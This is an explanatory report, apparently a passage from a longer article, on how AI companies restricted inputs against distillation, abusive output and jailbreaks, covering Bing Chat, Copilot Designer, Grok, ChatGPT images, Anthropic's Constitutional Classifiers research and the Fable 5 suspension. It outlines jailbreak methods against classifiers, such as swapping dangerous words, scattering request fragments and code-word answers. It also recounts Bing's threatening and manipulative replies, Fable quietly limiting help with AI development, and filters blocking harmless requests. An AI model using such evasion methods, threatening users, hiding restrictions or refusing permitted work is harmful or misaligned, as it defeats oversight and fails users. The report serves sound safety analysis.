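Banning accounts often only moved the copying elsewhere. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes copiers switching automatically to another access route when a developer blocks one. The agencies advised developers to monitor for unusual traffic and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that those answers are less useful as training data. That advice might be hard to follow for long, because the advisory also reports that copiers check the quality of their data to detect such countermeasures.

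Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards were degrading its results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Zhipu's employees chose those models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic has had more success in protecting Claude's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful as training data. It encrypts this reasoning before sending it to API customers, whose software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Copiers could sometimes get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. To prevent this, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions,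 tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

On some models, including those two, only the account that generated the reasoning or a linked account can now use it. The restriction protects customers as well as Anthropic. Panfilov and colleagues had decoded reasoning from session logs that developers had published online, and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in it.

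Some legitimate programs also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers must either adapt the programs or let the API drop the affected reasoning, in which case Claude works without it and may use many more tokens.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that copiers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Both ranges describe the same proportional reduction, so the improvement may apply only to hidden reasoning. Copiers can still train on the answers Claude shows to every customer.

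Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). The new classifiers had a false positive rate below 0.1%, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may still have to pay for it.

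By December, the firms copying models seemed to have turned to Google. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, said Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened theirs. The story relies on two unnamed sources, but the shift would fit Zhipu's earlier search for weaker safeguards.

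### Removing a leak or raising its price

Interface changes were the only measures that could remove a leak. Removing logit bias from an API stops the known attacks on the final layer, while only preventing its use together with probabilities makes them more expensive. It is unclear which change OpenAI and Google each made, so they may not have closed the leak completely. Anthropic's check on returned reasoning is a similar repair, because it blocks one way of getting at the encrypted text regardless of who tries it or how they word the request.

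The o1 warnings left the model unchanged but made probing its hidden reasoning riskier for users who cared about keeping their accounts. They probably mattered much less to someone with thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Distillation bans make copying harder by forcing the copier to buy new accounts, find new resellers or settle for a weaker model. How much this matters depends on how much data the copier needs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, but says a quick round of distillation can bring large gains in some skills. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect 15 million exchanges if it shrank by 90 percent, and 1.5 million if it shrank by 99 percent. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Bans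 cannot stop copying entirely while the company sells the model's answers, because those answers are the data the copier needs.

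## How well have turn limits, word blocklists and paywalls stopped harmful output?

Companies restrict inputs to keep phone numbers, hidden reasoning and weights inside their systems. They also restrict inputs to prevent output that is itself harmful, such as abusive replies and violent or sexual images. Four well-documented cases between 2023 and 2026 involved Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot Designer, xAI's Grok, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies released little data on how well their measures worked, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, campaign groups and security firms that tested prompts and reported the results.

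### Capping Bing's conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine and based on an OpenAI model. Users soon collected examples of disturbing replies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, some sounded despairing, some were manipulative, and others threatened the chatbot's supposed enemies with harm or lawsuits.

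Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the new Bing's first week, reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions. It thought most people would never see the problem because it took so much prompting. gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* reported that Microsoft's own testers had missed it because their conversations were not usually long or intricate.

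Two days after that post, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's input. Microsoft justified the cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

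The 1% figure is a poor measure of how many people the cap affected. It counts very long conversations, but the cap ended any conversation after five questions. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that normally ran longer than that. The cap was a third of the length at which the company had reported trouble, which left a wide safety margin but cut off many conversations that would have stayed harmless.

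Even so, a cap suited this flaw well. The worst replies depended on how much text had built up, not on its wording, so users could not get around the cap by rephrasing. Bing could also copy a user's tone in a short conversation, and Microsoft seems to have dealt with that separately. Tom's Hardware found that Bing had started ending conversations when users asked it "personal" questions, including "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?"

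The restrictions also affected questions about how the chatbot worked. cloud4scieng's *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023) reports a mid-February conversation with Bing about its use of logic. By March 25, Bing would start to answer such questions, then stop with a message that its reasoning processes were "confidential and permanent". The interruption suggests that a filter was checking the output as the model produced it.

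The cap provoked a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft began raising it within days. Microsoft also added a counter showing users where they were in the conversation and let them choose between more precise and more creative replies. Digital Trends and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported the later increases.

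| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |

The last of these caps allowed conversations longer than the 15 questions that had caused trouble, so Microsoft evidently believed by then that it had reduced the underlying problem. When Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, announced the ten-turn limit, he credited "steady progress" by the company's engineers. He did not say whether they had retrained the model, rewritten its instructions or added filters. The cap gave the engineers six weeks to work on the problem. Chatbots released since then routinely hold much longer conversations.

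### Blocking phrases in Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time and found that it could produce violent and sexual images. He had no part in developing it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), he reported this internally in December 2023 and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, but the company did not. Jones wrote to US senators in January, and in March to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

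The phrases "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis) do not refer to anything violent, but prompts using them had reportedly led to some of the scenes that Jones complained about. The generator also produced images of demons about to eat an infant and of Darth Vader standing next to mutilated children, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*.

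Within days of Jones's letter to Khan, Microsoft blocked all three phrases. It also began warning users that they could lose access for repeated violations, and the generator stopped making pictures of children playing assassins with assault rifles.

The model connected ordinary words with violent pictures. Blocking words stopped three known ways of triggering that connection, but nothing suggests that Microsoft removed it from the model. Other words still triggered it. The Decoder and Windows Central both cite tests by the broadcaster CNBC, which could still get violent pictures of car crashes, with pools of blood and mutilated faces. In one test, a request for an "automobile accident" produced women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. Copilot refused when Windows Central's reporter typed the same two words, but produced several pictures, none with the women, when he rephrased the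 request as a polite question. The generator also continued to copy Disney characters.

Copilot also blocked ordinary requests. It refused to draw "a pro choice person" or "a pro life person", so nobody could use either phrase to illustrate an article about the abortion debate. Microsoft acknowledged in the refusal message that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake" and suggested that users improve their prompt.

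The request for children with rifles produced a different refusal, which cited the chatbot's "ethical principles" and Microsoft's policies. The chatbot may have written this refusal itself, in which case Microsoft had probably also changed the chatbot's instructions. The blocked phrases, by contrast, seem to come from an ordinary word list.

Microsoft could have gone further and taken its image generator offline, as Jones had asked. The Decoder pointed out that Google had done this with its own generator after it drew Asian-looking people in Nazi uniforms. Doing so would have stopped the violent images completely, but it would also have prevented every legitimate use.

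### Grok's paywall

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which shares an owner with the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated both companies under a Canadian privacy law. The resulting report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), distinguishes three ways to use Grok. People can tag the @Grok account in a conversation on X, where it replies publicly. They can also open a Grok tab inside X or use Grok's separate app and website. In the tab and the app, other people see the results only if the user shares them.

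In late December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's. Users flooded @Grok with requests to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. Investigations and lawsuits followed in several countries, including suits by two US attorneys general reported in AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

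Grok already had input and output filters, some of which looked for words such as "child". xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had evaded its safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, contradicts this. It examined 20,000 images that @Grok made around the turn of the year and reported that simple, direct requests had been enough. If so, the filters barely guarded against such requests.

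xAI also had a commercial reason not to train Grok to refuse everything sexual. It offered a "Spicy" mode for adult content, and Musk said Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Grok therefore had to produce some sexual images and refuse others, depending on whether the person in them was real. This is a harder rule to enforce than a complete ban, whether the developer uses filters or training.

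On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation and editing through @Grok to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the separate Grok app was still free. Grok's website did not require a login, according to *Grok’d*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse.

The paywall changed who could use the public account. AI Forensics found that verified users had generated 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If no unverified users subscribed, @Grok would have made 78% fewer images. By The New York Times' conservative estimate, 41% of @Grok's images were sexualised images of women, so the images non-subscribers could no longer make on X probably included many harmless ones as well as abusive ones.

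AI Forensics criticised X for having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". CIR acknowledged the outrage at putting a price on abuse but saw some value in the paywall. Subscribers have to provide billing details, which makes abusers easier to identify and makes it harder for them to return after a ban. CIR conceded that payment in cryptocurrency weakens this safeguard, though it still takes more effort than opening a free account. Billing details help only if the company uses them to pursue abusers, and people could avoid providing them by using the free website.

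### The public account and the private chatbot

xAI also restricted what @Grok would do for subscribers. It told the Privacy Commissioner that from January 8 it had prevented the account from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. On January 14, X announced that nobody, subscribers included, could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that X would also block certain images by location ("geoblocking"), a measure that X said applied where such content was illegal. The rules differed depending on whether people tagged @Grok or opened the Grok tab, as Gizmodo pointed out.

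AI Forensics found that about half of the public account's images showed people in minimal clothing at the end of December, but fewer than 10% did on January 13 and 14. Most of that drop must have come before X's announcement on the evening of the 14th. It may have come from the earlier block on prompts, from the paywall's effect on who was asking, or from both. These figures are shares of the account's images, so they don't reflect any fall in the total number.

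For *Grok still produces sexualized images*, six male and three female Reuters reporters in the US and the UK gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and invented stories in which that person had not consented.

| Test dates in 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Success rate |
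|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first batch where Grok complied, the reporters had also told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the images to degrade the person. The lower rate in the second batch may mean that xAI had strengthened its safeguards, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. xAI did not say what it had changed between the two batches.

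xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the Grok tab and the separate app on January 14. The first Reuters tests began that day, so some may have run before the block took full effect, but that cannot explain the second batch two weeks later. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex, and xAI may have drawn its line there. Even so, the app had not become safe in that respect. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok's image tool that appeared to sexualise minors.

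The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Other companies had therefore managed to prevent the kind of image that Grok was still producing. The refusals could have come from training, filters or both, so they don't show which method works best.

Reuters could not always establish why Grok failed to produce a sexualised image. Grok responded to only seven of the 24 unsuccessful prompts with a message that the request was inappropriate. For the other 17, it gave no answer, showed a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else.

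Later reports still found abusive images on X, though fewer of them. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* described dozens of sexualised images of real people posted there over the previous month. None of the women was naked or appeared to be a minor. @Grok now declined or ignored many of the direct requests that had worked in January, so users described what they wanted indirectly. X did not respond to NBC's request for comment, but after the report came out it posted a statement listing prompt filters and "frequent model updates" among xAI's safeguards. xAI may therefore have changed the model too, but the statement did not explain how.

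In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of well-known women on Grok's own website, according to IBTimes UK. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts WIRED tried, while Gemini blocked one and complied with another. But researchers told WIRED that xAI's new filters seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and some users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules.

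X gave the Privacy Commissioner only one measure of its success, a drop of about half in "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Commissioner objected that X had not said how many violations there were to begin with, and that xAI had supplied no figures for the separate app. By the time the findings came out in June, xAI had closed the app's main image tool to non-paying users, limited how much they could generate through its chat, and improved its detection of requests to remove clothing. The Commissioner called these changes encouraging but concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

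### Violent pictures from an innocent prompt

In June 2026, ChatGPT turned out to have much the same flaw as Copilot Designer. Mindgard, a British company, had slightly altered a popular prompt for making funny pictures, and ChatGPT responded with gory or sexualised images, although the prompt specified neither gore nor sexual content. The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* describes one image of a dead young woman covered in blood and another of a frightened woman, tied up and gagged. The people pictured were AI-generated adults. The BBC did not publish the prompt.

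Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard made more small changes to the prompt and reported that it still produced disturbing pictures.

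According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the firm warned OpenAI in January about a method for making sexualised images of real and fictitious people. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but in June Mindgard showed the BBC a new image and said a different approach still worked.

An input filter is poorly suited to stopping this kind of failure because the prompt looks harmless. Jim Nightingale, who discovered the problem at Mindgard, thinks the pictures reflect the model's training data. If he is right, only changing the model would remove the cause. Checking the finished picture, where the violence is visible, is a more promising way to contain the problem. OpenAI already had systems to catch forbidden images before users saw them, but these pictures got through. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also adding protections that encourage the model not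 to make an image in response to the prompt, which could mean new instructions or further training.

Mindgard sells red teaming to AI companies, so it benefits commercially when people worry about flaws like this one. The BBC saw some of the images, so Mindgard probably didn't invent the problem, but the BBC did not report how often the prompt worked. In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the technique also worked on Grok, and supplied a video. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok refused repeatedly when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A few refusals would probably stop someone who found such a prompt by chance, but not a patient attacker.

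OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports tests of the company's newest image system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With one of the two new models, 1.09% of the prompts produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. For sexual content, the rate was 0.52%, compared with 2.07%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The company's classifiers blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and another 10.4% led to a harmless picture.

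Those rates are low, but OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of prompts, whereas Mindgard kept changing its prompt until it worked. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that security researchers had found another method, which got past the filters of recent OpenAI and Google image models with some consistency.

No one has measured how many harmless requests OpenAI's new safeguards block. The original prompt was a popular joke, so the safeguards may have blocked some people who wanted only the joke.

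### The four cases compared

The table lists Grok twice, because the public account and the private chatbot had such different results.

| Case | Flaw | Measure | Later findings | Legitimate use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Disturbing replies in long conversations | Five turns per conversation and 50 per day | No systematic test; Microsoft allowed 20 turns after six weeks | Longer conversations and questions about the chatbot |
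| Copilot Designer, 2024 | Violent images from neutral phrases | Blocked phrases and warnings of suspension | Other requests still produced violent images | Pictures requested with either abortion phrase |
| Grok's public account, 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people's photographs | Paywall, blocked requests and geoblocking | Images of people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10%; indirect requests still worked in April | All free image-making through the account |
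| Grok's private chatbot, 2026 | The same | Blocked requests, then limits on free use of the app | 45 of 55 prompts worked in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January | Much of the app's free image-making |
| ChatGPT images, 2026 | Gory or sexualised images from a harmless-looking prompt | Safeguards against that type of prompt | Small changes still worked, according to Mindgard | Unknown |

Bing's turn limit came closest to containing the flaw it targeted, because the worst behaviour occurred only in long conversations. It also restricted ordinary users the most. Copilot's blocklist restricted them less, but it covered only a few of the prompts that led to violent images. The paywall did not address the content of the images, and it would not have protected anyone from an abuser willing to pay.

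### Speed and casual misuse

Companies could put these measures in place quickly once they decided to use them. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations two days after describing the problem, and it blocked phrases in Copilot within days of Jones's letter to the Federal Trade Commission.

Deciding to act was often the slowest step. Jones reported the violent images internally about three months before Microsoft blocked the phrases, and Mindgard waited from May until the BBC became involved in June. xAI began investigating on December 28 but took more than ten days to introduce its technical measures. The Privacy Commissioner considered that too slow because Grok might have been producing millions of abusive images in the meantime.

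The measures also reduced casual misuse, and the best evidence for this comes from @Grok. CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive images from one hour on January 7, and more than half contained similar or repeated wording. Many users were evidently copying a prompt they had seen others use, so CIR argued that blocking key phrases could quickly stop much of the abuse without greatly affecting other users. Two days later, its analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to create child sexual abuse material.

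A phrase filter can stop most people who copy a prompt, even if it hardly delays those who experiment with the wording. This would explain why the flood of images on X subsided while NBC could still find new examples in April. The reduction mattered to the people in the photographs, even though the private chatbot remained open. In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the account had often been publishing an altered picture of a woman directly beneath the original.

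## Do trained classifiers hold up better than word lists?

Microsoft's blocklist for Copilot Designer stopped the phrase "pro choice", but other phrases still produced the violent pictures. Developers train a classifier on many examples of harmful and harmless requests, so it can catch wordings that nobody has listed. In published tests, classifiers have handled new attacks much better than pattern lists, and some have withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past them. They still miss some attacks, and catching more usually means blocking more harmless requests.

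### How a classifier scores a request

Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the restricted ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers, some permitted and some restricted. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use them to train another language model to tell the two kinds apart.

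The classifier gives each new request a score, roughly the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. Suppose a nurse's question about overdoses scores 0.55 and a disguised request for help with a nerve agent scores 0.60. A threshold of 0.50 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.70 lets both through. A threshold of 0.58 would separate these two, but across millions of requests the scores of harmless and harmful ones overlap, so any threshold blocks some harmless requests and misses some attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

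To limit false positives, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on refusals, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. In longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the classifiers were allowed to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point.

A second classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses the threshold. Users can still watch a reply appear word by word, but the system cannot take back what it has already shown them. In one test, a programming error let people see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak.

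### Learning from a single example

When a company discovers a new jailbreak, it can add a pattern to a blocklist or retrain its classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared these options using six known jailbreaking strategies. They gave each defence a few successful examples of every strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. One defence used this material to write text patterns to block. Another used it to fine-tune a classifier, with the threshold reset so that the system refused no more requests than before.

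The researchers first tested the defences on new prompts that used the same strategies. With one example of each strategy, both the patterns and the classifier cut the attackers' success rate more than fifteenfold. The researchers then altered the strategies, for example by disguising a request in Morse code instead of the code used in the earlier examples. The patterns did much worse on these variants. The fine-tuned classifier still reduced successful attacks by 93.6% on average, compared with 99.6% for the original strategies.

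The imitations accounted for much of this. When the researchers trained the classifier without them, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 imitations per strategy.

If anything, the experiment favored word lists, because a language model had repeatedly refined the patterns, whereas Microsoft seems to have blocked three phrases. However, the protected models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the researchers chose their variants in advance, while a real attacker would keep changing a prompt until it worked. A company also has to see a jailbreak before it can train against it, and Peng and colleagues warned that rapid updates may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

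### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, and the best-known results come from different versions.

Anthropic tested a prototype classifier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak the model, about 183 of whom took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had found one. But the prototype blocked about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot close to useless.

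The second version refused far less often, and Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of these succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

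In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, an obvious way around a blocklist, was among the most successful methods.

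The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a commercial service it could have updated them as attacks came in.

Willison was disappointed that the earlier challenge counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But real steps are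 not independent, and partial answers may also help. The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only one working exploit.

### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks on these classifiers exposed. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

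Disguises like these can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that worsened the answers less.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This made serious jailbreaks rarer but took 50% more computing power to run. To reduce this, the researchers had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a "linear probe", a simple calculation on signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic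 to the larger classifier, and the system then combined their scores.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
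|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the last system, and they would have expected fewer than two in that many attempts at the two-stage system's rate. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but other expert testers found some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

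### Rare attacks and common mistakes

Low error rates can still affect many people, because harmful requests are so rare. If a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests blocked: 99% of 100, or 99.
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.1% of 9,999,900, or about 10,000.

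About 99 of every 100 blocked requests would be harmless. Halving the false positive rate would let through about 5,000 more harmless requests, but nearly all blocked requests would still be harmless. Blocking so many harmless requests may be reasonable when the aim is to stop requests for nerve agents, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to stop requests for rude jokes.

False positives also affect some users more than others. The classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals overall had a more noticeable effect on questions about chemistry. A chemistry student could therefore have harmless questions refused repeatedly while most other users never had one refused.

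### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic made Fable available to everyone and offered Mythos only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable's safeguards sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable answer them.

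Users first complained about a hidden restriction. According to Fortune (2026), Fable limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing, and that a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction and made it visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

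Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary.

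On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

The government cited national security. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's most dangerous abilities were imminent. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s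 Fable and Mythos models*, that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Officials therefore seem to have thought Anthropic was declining to act on a serious flaw.

Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models the company tested could also reproduce the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

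CyberScoop also wrote that the abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. So the report probably did not show that Fable gave anyone a dangerous new ability. But Anthropic's tests could not show whether a more skilled attacker could have taken the technique further. Anthropic mainly defended what had already happened rather than addressing the officials' worry about what might come next.

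### The repair

The controls ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The repair was an input restriction, and Anthropic described no change to the model's weights. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. The repair therefore probably makes little difference to anyone repeating Amazon's exact experiment. It would matter more to someone using the technique to look for flaws that only Fable could find.

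Programmers were affected because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin", as the company calls it, is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any previous model, and it considers Amazon's technique an intrusion into that margin.

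Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They allow many lower-risk requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but also block a large share as part of the safety margin. They are meant to allow ordinary debugging and patching but sometimes block these by mistake.

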